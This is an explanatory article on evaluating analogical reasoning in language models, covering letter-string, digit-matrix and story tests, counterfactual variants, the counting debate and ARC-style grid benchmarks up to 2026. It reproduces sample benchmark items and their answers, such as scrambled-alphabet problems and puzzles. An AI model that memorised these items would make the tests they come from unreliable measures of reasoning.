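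A model may need little analogical reasoning to score well on such problems. In vegetable : cabbage :: insect : ?, the choices are "beetle" and "frog". A model could ignore the first pair and still prefer "beetle", because a beetle is an insect. The problem love : hate :: rich : ? is a better test, since both "poor" and "wealthy" go with "rich", and only the first pair shows that the answer must be an opposite. Lewis and Mitchell left word analogies out of their study because they thought models could solve them easily using the lists of numbers that represent individual words.

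On the Jones problems, GPT-3's odds of success were about three times as high for near analogies as for far ones (odds ratio 3.24, interval 1.24 to 8.5). People also found the far analogies harder. This similarity is consistent with human-like reasoning, but it could also arise if GPT-3 relied partly on how closely words are associated.

Earlier versions of GPT-3 hint at where these abilities came from. Webb and colleagues found that the original 2020 model did relatively well on word analogies. A version with extra training on computer code did well on digit matrices and letter strings but scored near chance on word analogies. The version in the main study, which OpenAI had also trained to respond to prompts, was good at all three. The researchers suspect that code helped with the first two tasks because it also consists of simple characters in regular patterns. Comparing these versions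 is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a model can be good at one kind of analogy problem without being good at another. It also casts some doubt on the idea that all of GPT-3's ability came from predicting ordinary text.

### Analogies between stories

In the story test, GPT-3 did worse than people. The test used 18 stories that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993. In one of them, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla but misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The solver then reads two more stories and chooses the one more analogous to the first.

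In the far version, both stories are about a country called Zerdia that makes advanced computers. In the correct story, a neighbour's missiles miss Zerdia, Zerdia offers to sell the neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. In the incorrect one, Zerdia first sells the neighbour a computer to secure the promise, but the neighbour attacks anyway, using missiles guided by Zerdian computers. Both stories contain an attack, a transfer and a promise, but only the correct one has the same causal structure as Karla's story. The near version replaces the countries with an eagle and a sportsman, so the characters also resemble those in Karla's story.

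Fifty-four students each judged 18 sets, half near and half far, and 15 students made no mistakes. GPT-3 judged all the near and far pairs in both orders, for 72 comparisons. Its odds of answering correctly were 0.37 times the students' (0.21 to 0.63). GPT-3 did clearly better than the 50% the researchers assumed for guessing on the near comparisons (P = 0.0039), but not on the far ones (P = 0.065).

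With 36 comparisons of each kind, those P values correspond to 27 correct answers (75%) for the near stories and 24 (67%) for the far ones. One more correct far answer would have lowered P to 0.029, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The far result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 could recognise far analogies, and weaker still because each story is counted twice. It does not show that GPT-3 was unable to recognise them.

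GPT-4, which had just come out when the team was revising the paper, was nearly perfect on the near stories and got 27 of the 36 far ones right. But Lewis and Mitchell examined those answers and found that GPT-4 was right 16 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and only 11 out of 18 when it came second. The order has nothing to do with the analogy, so part of GPT-4's score reflects a preference for the first story.

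### The tumour and the gumballs

The informal trials come closest to how people use analogy to solve problems. Webb and colleagues first gave GPT-3 Duncker's tumour puzzle on its own, and it proposed brachytherapy, a real treatment in which doctors place a radioactive source in or near the tumour. When they put the general's story before the puzzle, GPT-3 proposed sending weaker rays along different paths so that they reach the tumour together. When asked about each match, it also paired the general with the doctor, the dictator with the tumour and the army with the rays.

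The fortress story is famous, and GPT-3 could name the journal and year of the 1980 study, so the researchers also tried less familiar stories. In one, a laboratory assistant repairs the filament of a sealed lightbulb with several weak laser beams that meet at the filament. GPT-3 again found the solution of converging rays. Its explanation repeated the end of the story almost word for word, with healthy tissue in place of the glass. Holyoak called this copying with substitution, though the lightbulb story is so close to the puzzle that few substitutions were needed. A version with ultrasound, which resembles the puzzle less, also worked.

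The team then placed the general's story between two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and identical twins. GPT-3 again suggested brachytherapy, and added stereotactic radiotherapy. Doctors usually perform that treatment with many converging beams, but GPT-3 described a single focused beam. When the team added to the prompt that one of the stories might contain a hint, GPT-3 identified the general's tactic and applied it to the rays.

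Many participants in Gick and Holyoak's experiments also found the converging-rays solution only after a hint (Pedone, 2001). Those experiments tested groups of people, but the UCLA team reported only one answer from GPT-3 for each prompt. One failure with distracting stories and one success with a hint are consistent with a human-like difficulty in noticing the right source story, but they are too few to show how often GPT-3 had this difficulty.

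Unlike a person, GPT-3 kept nothing from one session to the next. Once the researchers cleared the prompt, it returned to its original answer.

The gumball problem was much harder for GPT-3. It comes from an experiment with children by Holyoak, Junn and Billman (1984), in *Development of Analogical Problem-Solving Skill*. A child sits at a table with a bowl of gumballs within reach and an empty bowl farther away. The task is to move the gumballs to the empty bowl without leaving the chair, using a walking cane, a large sheet of heavy paper, a cardboard tube, scissors, string, tape, paper clips and rubber bands. Some children first heard a story about a genie who had to move jewels from one bottle to another. In one version, he pulls the second bottle closer with a magic staff. In the other, he rolls his magic carpet into a tube and sends the jewels through it.

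All ten preschoolers who heard the staff story used the cane to pull the empty bowl closer, five of them without a hint. One of the ten who heard no story did so. The carpet story was harder to apply. Three of the ten preschoolers who heard it rolled the paper into a tube, compared with one of ten who heard no story. All ten of the older children, aged ten to twelve, rolled the paper, most of them after a hint.

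GPT-3 received the same stories. After the staff story, it proposed cutting the cardboard tube in half, making a rope from strips of paper and pulling on the cane until the gumballs moved to the other bowl, without explaining how this would work. After the carpet story, it came close to a solution. It proposed rolling paper into a tube between the bowls, but its plan also involved unnecessarily cutting the paper in two first and then using the cane to push the gumballs through.

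The researchers blamed poor physical reasoning, because GPT-3 could match the genie's bottles to the bowls and his jewels to the gumballs. That is plausible, especially since the children handled real objects, but GPT-3's account of the staff story suggests that the mapping failed too. It matched the staff to "the rope and walking cane" together and described the staff as stretching between the bottles. It left out the relation that solves the problem, which is that the genie used the staff to pull one of the bottles closer.

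### Repeating the study with an open model

People outside OpenAI could not inspect text-davinci-003, and they could not repeat the original tests on it after the company withdrew it. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Chiara Saponaro and Marco Marelli therefore used Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their 2025 paper, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, covers three of the four tests. They kept the original digit matrices and letter strings but added more stories, because the original 18 were too few to detect the effects reliably.

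The digit-matrix and story effects appeared again with Mixtral, in the same direction and statistically significant. The advantage over people on the digit matrices was therefore not limited to one company's model or its undisclosed training. Mixtral did not outperform people on the letter strings. This could be because the two models differ, or because the original result was weak, since GPT-3's lead on that task had depended on the prompt and on which people took the test.

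## Tests with altered problems

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's high scores in the UCLA study might reflect the problems' similarity to its training text rather than reasoning about relations. Many websites discuss letter-string problems, as the UCLA team had acknowledged during peer review. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of such a problem, it supplied some. They treated this as only circumstantial evidence, because ChatGPT had more training text than GPT-3.

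The UCLA team replied that it had invented the digit matrices and several kinds of letter-string problem. But a new problem can still be similar enough to old ones to help a model solve it.

Hodel and West also doubted that comparisons with people could show whether GPT-3 reasons by analogy. GPT-3's accuracy fell as problems became more complex, as people's does. But it would also fall if the training text contained few solutions to complex problems, which is likely if people find them hard. Outscoring people is also weak evidence, because adults would probably outscore children on these tests, and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy.

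Outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training text for similar problems, so researchers alter the test problems instead. A counterfactual task keeps the relation behind a familiar problem but changes the material, so that the new problem is unlikely to resemble anything the model has read. A model that uses the relation should do about as well as before, while one that relies on resemblance to its training text should do worse.

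A drop in accuracy can have other causes, though. The solver may misread the new instructions, which researchers check by asking simple questions about the altered material. The alteration may also require an extra skill. Testing people on the same problems shows whether the alteration made the problems harder for people, but a skill that people find easy may still be hard for a language model. Most of the dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about whether one such skill, counting, explained their failures.

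### A problem in a scrambled alphabet

Hodel and West put the 26 letters in a random order and printed them in one line above each problem. The table adds their positions:

| Positions | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| 14 to 26 | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |

One of their problems is q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ?

1. The first three letters of the source stay the same, and v becomes m.
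2. In this alphabet g follows v, and m follows g, so m is two steps after v.
3. The last letter of the target is f. One step on is z, and two steps on is t.

The answer is k w b t. A solver who found the rule but reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer k w b h.

If π(x) is the position of letter x in the alphabet, the rule replaces the last letter x with the letter at position π(x) + 2. Here π(v) = 16, so v becomes m, the letter at position 18, and π(f) = 7, so f becomes t, the letter at position 9. The same rule works in the ordinary alphabet, because scrambling changes only the letters' positions.

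The problems used a step of two because, with a step of one, a model could sometimes produce the right answer by copying the next stretch of the printed alphabet.

### How far accuracy fell

Hodel and West gave GPT-3 50 problems of each of the six transformation types, and 121 students at the University of Washington solved 18 problems each. The students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types: extending a sequence, replacing a letter with its successor, replacing a letter with its predecessor, and fixing a letter that does not belong. It stayed close to its earlier accuracy only when removing a repeated letter or sorting.

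Those two types are the only ones in which every letter of the answer already appears in the target. GPT-3 failed on the types that required a new letter from the alphabet. This could be because it depends on the familiar order, or because it has trouble finding its place in a list.

Another of their results complicates the first reading. A step of two also lowered GPT-3's accuracy in the ordinary alphabet, on every type except removing a repeated letter. GPT-3 certainly had the ordinary alphabet in its training data, so the unfamiliar order cannot have been its only difficulty. (A change such as a b c d → a b c f is presumably rarer in ordinary text than one that ends in e, so the training-data explanation survives in a weaker form.)

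The check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet was lenient. With the scrambled order and a step of one, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type except the predecessor. Since it lost up to 70% of its accuracy on this easier version, it may not have fully understood the instruction.

Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. They tested three OpenAI models and recruited 263 people online. As in the UCLA study, some targets also differed from the source by one or more generalisations, such as doubled letters or a reversed order.

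| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

These are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, so the gaps in the table do not measure the effect of scrambling. Lewis and Mitchell's breakdown by alphabet shows that, on problems with no generalisation, people's accuracy stayed roughly level however many letters had moved, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Harder problems are less informative because people and models did badly even in the ordinary alphabet, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The near tie between people and GPT-3 at one generalisation also makes GPT-3 look better than it should, because its average leaves out the symbol problems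 of that kind, which people found very hard. OpenAI had withdrawn the model before it could be tested on them.

In 2024, Claire Stevenson and colleagues compared several models with children and adults on a small set of similar problems in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like people can?*, which also circulates with "children" in place of "people" in the title. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models again did poorly on the altered versions compared with people.

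Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension more strictly than Hodel and West did. They asked each model directly which letter came after a given letter in the new alphabet. GPT-3 answered correctly in 82% of the cases where one of the two letters had moved. GPT-4 was always right, even for letters that had moved and for symbols, and it named the preceding letter correctly at least 97% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore identify the next letter in these alphabets, but it still often failed to apply that order in an analogy.

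People and the models also made different mistakes. People often followed a different rule that also fits the source. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l could become i j k e, on the rule "replace the last letter with e". These answers made up 39% of a sample of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. These slips are the clearest sign in the data that the familiar order was interfering, though Lewis and Mitchell don't count them separately.

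### Altered matrices and stories

Digit matrices allow a test that involves no alphabet at all. Lewis and Mitchell put the empty cell in a random position instead of the last one, as in this example:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ? | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |

Each row contains 2, 5 and 6 in a different order, so the missing digit is 5. The reasoning would be the same if the blank were in the bottom-right corner. In a second alteration, Lewis and Mitchell left the blank in the corner and replaced the digits with symbols.

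| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points but did not affect people's. Replacing numbers with symbols made almost no difference for either people or models, although this comparison leaves out progressions, because symbols have no natural order. These results do not fit the idea that the models had simply memorised number patterns, since symbols should then have lowered their accuracy sharply. The models could evidently apply rules such as "the same three items in every row" to new items, but not reliably when the answer belonged somewhere other than the end.

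Language models learn to produce what comes next, and when the blank is in the last cell, the answer is what comes next. This may explain the result, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test it. They did check whether the models could find the blank in a simple matrix. GPT-4 found it in all nine positions and GPT-3.5 in six, so misreading the format could account for some of GPT-3.5's drop in performance but probably not for GPT-4's.

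In the story test, Lewis and Mitchell made an even smaller change, to the order of the answer choices. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If order made no difference to GPT-4, all five of its mistakes would fall in the same order only about one time in sixteen (2 × 0.5⁵). Eighteen stories is a small sample, but GPT-4 had also favoured the first story in the UCLA study.

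Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct stories often followed the source sentence by sentence. In one source, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, decides to get some to find out, and then cannot reach them. In the correct match, a girl called Cindy suspects some records are bad, decides to buy them to find out, and then cannot afford them. In the incorrect story, Cindy decides the records are probably boring only after finding that they cost too much. A solver could therefore rule out the incorrect story by the order of its sentences as well as by its causal structure.

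When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. The wording had apparently helped both somewhat. GPT-4's larger drop amounts to five answers out of 36, too few to establish that it depended on the wording more than people did.

### Was the obstacle counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation for models' errors on problems with scrambled alphabets. They argued that a model has to convert each letter into its position in an unfamiliar list, which requires precise counting. Language models of the time were known to count badly. If counting was the obstacle, a model that could count by other means should solve the analogies.

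They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code, but with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people recruited online. Nobody told it to use code or suggested that positions mattered.

The preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), includes GPT-4's full solution to the problem above. GPT-4 listed the scrambled alphabet in a short program and looked up the positions of q a h v and q a h m. It identified that only the last position had changed, by two, and wrote a second program to add two to the position of f.

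The version with code could also reason in writing before it answered, while GPT-4 alone had to answer at once. The published paper separates these two effects with two further conditions. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing without code, it did better than when it answered at once, but worse than people and worse than it did with code. When the researchers told the version with code not to run any, it scored 22.5%, about the same as GPT-4 alone. The ability to run code therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

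Webb and colleagues also tested the suspected weakness directly. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, for distances from −2 to 2, and it answered correctly 10.8% of the time. A solver who knew that range and guessed at random would be right about twice as often.

Hodel and West had published their problems before the training text of this GPT-4 ended, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new alphabet and got almost the same results. An older GPT-4, whose training text ended before the problems appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

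"The human level" was not high in this experiment. The preprint's tables of errors show that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. In the published study, people averaged 51.5% on problems with a step of two. They also did clearly worse on these than on problems with a step of one, whereas Hodel and West's students did equally well on every version they were given. The instructions may explain this difference, because Hodel and West gave their students an extra example to introduce the scrambled alphabet, while the example that Webb and colleagues used did not involve it. Either way, the claim that scrambling leaves people unaffected is less secure than it looked in 2023.

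### What the reply does not explain

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise that the problems require counting. In b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ?, n comes straight after t in the printed alphabet, and s comes straight after c, so the answer is p d i s. A person can see this without knowing that t is the ninth letter or c the twenty-fourth. GPT-4 with code instead turns the letters into numbers:

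6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10; 21 22 23 24 → ?

The model answers 21 22 23 25 and turns the numbers back into letters. Lewis and Mitchell objected that this is not the kind of reasoning the test was meant to measure. Hofstadter and Mitchell, who built computer models of letter-string analogies, had written in 1994 that the problems should not depend on arithmetic.

Converting each letter x to its position π(x) changes the task, because a problem in a scrambled alphabet then becomes identical to the matching problem in the ordinary one. The problems were altered to make the order of the letters unfamiliar, but the program removes that order before the analogy begins, leaving a number pattern of a kind that is common in training text.

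Webb and colleagues accepted that GPT-4 had turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and argued that people do the same when they use an analogy. GPT-4 also chose the conversion and wrote the program itself. This is a fair answer to the charge that it could only repeat what it had read, because its training text would not have included instructions for treating this particular problem in this way. It is a weaker answer to Lewis and Mitchell's claim about robustness, because people applied "next" directly to a new order, while GPT-4 mostly needed a tool to convert the problem into a familiar one.

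Difficulty with counting is a natural explanation for the failures on problems with a step of two, but it fits other failures less well. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code got nine of ten sequence-extension problems wrong at that step size because it assumed a step of one instead of using code to check the distance in the source. The one time it did check, it got the answer right. But Lewis and Mitchell mostly used a step of one, and GPT-4 could name the next letter or symbol almost perfectly, so it was able to apply the relation. It may have failed to recognise the relation in the source, since seeing that n follows t is a different task from saying what follows t. Webb and colleagues' figure of 10.8% suggests this, though it is a stretch to call that a counting problem when the two letters are side by side.

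Code helped little with some transformations. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code gave the intended answer to none of the 20 problems that required fixing a sequence and to only 6 of the 20 sorting problems. Sixteen of its answers to the fixing problems followed another valid rule, such as replacing a letter in a given position, so not all of these answers were failures of reasoning.

The results with the moved blank are harder to reconcile with the reply. Filling in the missing 5 in a row that contains 2 and 6 does not involve an alphabet or positions in a list, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was. Webb and colleagues did not discuss this result or test GPT-4 with code on it. They did argue more generally that researchers should separate a core ability from the other skills a test happens to require, as psychologists do when they test young children. That argument applies here, but it can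 be used to excuse any failure after the fact. The counting explanation avoided this problem because it led to a prediction that the experiment with code confirmed. Nobody in this exchange offered a comparable test for the moved blank, so that result remains the best evidence that GPT-4's success depended on the format of the problem.

### Five models from 2026

All of these experiments used models that have long since been surpassed. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on the scrambled-alphabet problems of Webb and colleagues. Each model attempted 600 problems at each step size, 100 of each transformation type.

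| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

At a step of two, four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people averaged in the earlier study, and GPT-5.4 came close to a perfect score. A scrambled alphabet therefore no longer stops the best models from solving these problems. GLM-5.3 still has the old weakness, since its accuracy halved when the step was lengthened.

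Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 managed without the tool that GPT-4 had needed. The amount of reasoning did matter. GPT-5.4's reasoning effort can be adjusted, and with a step of one it scored 89.33% at low effort (64 mistakes) and 99.17% at high effort (5 mistakes). A model that writes out intermediate steps can number the letters in text, so it may get some of the benefit of code without running any.

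Longer reasoning did not help in every comparison. GLM-5.3 was the least accurate model, though it took an average of 63.8 seconds per problem, compared with 11.4 seconds for GPT-5.4 at high effort. Response times also depend on the company's computers, so they are a poor measure of how much reasoning a model does. GPT-5.4 was the only model that Long and colleagues tested at several settings, and they did not try to give the five models equal computing budgets, so the ranking applies to the particular configurations tested.

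The models again made many errors when fixing a sequence. At a step of two, Kimi K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer as correct, but GPT-4 with code had often answered this type of problem using another valid rule. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a different choice of rule, but the accuracy figures alone do not show whether they do.

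These problems were designed to be unlike anything in the training text, but that may no longer be true in 2026. Hodel and West and later Webb and colleagues put their problem sets online, and Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, so newer models could have seen that alphabet in training. However, stored answers cannot easily explain the difference between GPT-5.4's two effort settings, because the weights are the same at both, so at least the last ten points of its score seem to come from work the model does while answering.

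### Consistency across close variants

A model with a high average score can still solve one version of a problem and miss another that is no harder, as happened when the blank was moved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout.

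The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five got full marks when one success within four tries was enough, so they were able to solve the problems but did not do so reliably.

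Part of this drop would occur even if altering the questions had no effect on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong.

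The exam bears on analogy only indirectly. Its designers planned a category for problems of the form "A is to B as C is to D", but the finished exam has no questions in that category. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. That is mildly encouraging for analogies in text, where GPT-5.4 also gained from extra effort. But GPT-5.4's score of 99.17% comes from one alphabet, and does not show how often it would solve the same analogy in four different alphabets.

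## Analogies between stories, distant subjects and grid puzzles

Letters and digits have few properties besides their order, so anyone solving a letter-string or digit problem knows roughly what to look for. Most everyday analogies concern things with many properties, and the solver must first find the few that matter. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, illustrate this with a puzzle that pairs animals with symbols. These are some of its rows:

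| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| horse | * * * * |
| ant | ! ! ! ! ! ! |
| chicken | ! ! |
| dog | * * * * |
| human | ? |

The number of symbols matches the number of legs, and asterisks mark mammals, so the answer is two asterisks. The mapping is easy once the solver has picked out legs and mammals from everything else people know about horses and chickens, such as their size and diet, but picking them out is hard. Musker and colleagues call this step re-representation. Structure-mapping theory largely leaves it out because it starts from relations already written down. Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Mitchell, does search for a suitable description, but researchers have applied it successfully only to artificial problems such as letter strings.

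Analogies are also difficult because a wrong answer can share more surface features with the source than the right answer does. A solver that relies on those features will choose the wrong answer.

### Stories with misleading alternatives

*ARN* (2023), short for Analogical Reasoning on Narratives, introduced a test with 1,096 sets of three stories. Each set has a source story, an analogous story and a distractor, and the solver has to pick the analogous one. The stories carry proverb-like messages, so two of them can make the same point about quite different people and events. The analogous story and the distractor can each be near to the source or far from it, which gives four combinations:

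| | Near distractor | Far distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Near analogy | Both stories look like the source | Resemblance points to the right story |
| Far analogy | Resemblance points to the wrong story | Neither story looks like the source |

Models in 2023 could recognise near analogies. GPT-4 did best on average, but on far analogies it scored below the level of random guessing when the prompt contained no solved examples. A model that saw no connection at all would score about 50%, so something must have drawn GPT-4 towards the wrong story, most likely surface likeness. (In the Gentner stories that GPT-3 had judged, both choices resembled the source equally, so this error could not show up.)

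Solved examples with written-out reasoning improved the models' results on far analogies but worsened them on near ones. The examples may have led the models to rely less on resemblance. Better comparison of structure alone should not have worsened the results on near analogies, because their structure matches too.

A more recent approach has a model describe each story in general terms before anything is compared. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, built a system called YARN in which a language model first splits a story into events and then labels each event at several levels. One of the ARN stories is about Johnny, who has too many projects and deadlines, keeps working as hard as he can and gets the offer of a raise. Some of its events come out like this:

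| Event | General meaning | Value | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny had too many projects | tasks workload | struggle | main event |
| Johnny was stressed | emotion stress | struggle | challenge |
| Johnny kept working hard | work dedication | effort | action |
| Johnny's boss offered a raise | work reward | gain | conclusion |

A fourth level groups neighbouring events into stages, such as "reward for dedication". A separate component then compares every labelled event in one story with every labelled event in the other, scores their similarity and builds a one-to-one mapping. The candidate story with the highest-scoring mapping is the answer. For example, "tasks workload" can match "relationship loss" in a story about a couple, because both are struggles and main events. The labels also identify a near distractor when one story ends in a reward and the other in a rejection.

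Adding these descriptions consistently improved the system's results, which matched or exceeded those of language models that judged the stories directly. Language models can therefore supply useful abstract descriptions when asked, and some of their failures on far analogies may come from not doing so unprompted. The experiment is less informative about whether they can do the mapping, because a different component of YARN performs that step.

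Some of the remaining errors came from descriptions that were too general or too specific, a problem Gick and Holyoak had noticed with the fortress story and the tumour problem. The right level of generality depends on the rest of the story. "Tomorrow is their second anniversary" could stand for planning, but after a series of hardships it stands for success. The system also had trouble when a story left causes unstated.

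### People and models on the same puzzles

Musker and colleagues gave people and language models two kinds of puzzle in which words are the source and symbols are the target. The first depends on relations between words:

square → C C C; rectangle → c c c; circle → C C; oval → ?

A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle. Stretching the shape corresponds to changing capitals to small letters, so the answer is c c. The best models matched people in several versions of this task, but reordering the rows and adding an irrelevant row, such as pillow → A P, each affected models more than people.

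A solver can also get the original version right without reading the words, because C C C, c c c, C C suggests c c. Reordering the rows makes that sequence harder to continue but doesn't change the relations between the words. If the models relied more on the sequence than people did, this would explain why the order affected them more. It would also fit the earlier result with digit matrices, where moving the blank lowered GPT-4's performance but not people's.

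Musker and colleagues included versions that isolate the role of the words, for instance by removing them or replacing them with unrelated ones. In the version that depends most on meaning, the given pairs are pants → H # H, glove → X # X, torso → V, foot → Z, head → M and shirt → V # V, and the task is to find the symbols for "hat". A shirt covers the torso, and its symbols are the torso's letter on both sides of a #. A hat covers the head, so its symbols are M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have four reasonable answers and therefore a 25% chance of being right.

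The second kind of puzzle, such as the one about legs and mammals, cannot be solved from the symbols alone. On these puzzles, the best model matched people in every condition and beat them when the solver had to combine several properties, the condition people found hardest. This is good evidence that a language model can find the relevant properties of ordinary concepts, the step the older theories left out.

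Musker and colleagues conclude that language models may offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy, which shows one way that general learning could produce the ability. They doubt that the models offer a "how-actually" explanation, because people and models react differently to distractions and changes of order.

### Grid puzzles and the state of ARC-AGI

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the researcher François Chollet published in 2019, uses coloured grids instead of words. Each task demonstrates a transformation on a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and columns, but an invented task with a single row is enough to show the format:

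| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2 5 8 | 5 |
| Second demonstration | 1 1 4 7 7 | 4 |
| Test | 3 9 6 | ? |

The natural rule is to keep only the middle cell, so the answer is 9. The demonstrations are the sources and the test grid is the target. The cell's position in the row carries over, since its colour changes every time.

Scores on ARC have risen quickly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the tasks, and that an early version of OpenAI's o3 then reached 88% on a different set. The organisers made a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on it was 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in December 2026, when four teams passed 85%.

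*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, a competition entry that runs an openly available model as several independent agents. Each agent writes and tests programs that might perform the transformation, and another process then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed grids. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score measures the whole system rather than what a language model does when it reads a puzzle once.

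ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Leading models scored below 1% at first. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in GPT-5.6. Part of the early difficulty therefore came from limited memory between moves, which has little to do with seeing analogies.

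### From melting ice to coloured cells

The ARC benchmarks mostly test near analogies, since a task's demonstrations and test grid are the same kind of thing. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) therefore introduces 200 grid tasks whose rules come from real objects and events. In one, teal cells stand for ice, blue cells for cold water and red cells for hot water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both then turn into cold water. The number of cells stays the same. In another, the solver must recognise a cat in the grid and colour its eyes, ears and tail red.

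Nobody tells the solver that the grid represents ice or a cat. As in the tumour puzzle without a hint, the solver has to retrieve the source from memory, but here the source and target are further apart, because a grid of colours has almost nothing in common with melting ice.

Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, with at least six people assigned to each task. Chen and colleagues also tested four models, which had to write out the final grid directly. They scored everyone both strictly and with allowance for small slips that left the intended rule clear:

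| Solver | Strict score | Allowing small slips |
|---|---|---|
| Students, average | 58.35% | 68.96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.33% | 51.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.19% | 43.06% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.66% | 24.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.18% | 8.61% |

The gap between students and models was wider than the table suggests, because each student had one attempt, whereas a model got credit if any of twelve attempts succeeded, across different prompts and versions with and without images. For 93.5% of the tasks, at least two students found the solution even under strict scoring, so few of the tasks were unreasonable.

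However, these scores are a poor guide to the newest models. All four models had successors by the time *ARCANA* appeared in October 2026, and Chen and colleagues ran them at the default reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 solved only about 23% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks in a trial by Beger and colleagues, but the best systems have since passed 90% on that benchmark's private set. A similar jump on ARCANA would not be surprising, but nobody has reported one yet.

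Finding the right source did help. Students who described a valid analogy were more likely to draw the right grid, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. In the tasks about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always named a correct analogy and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none. But the analogy is not always necessary. One task represents Kepler's second law, by which the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver who merely notices that the number of purple cells stays constant can get it right without thinking of planets. (Only one of six students solved it, and Chen and colleagues admit that it is a little far-fetched.)

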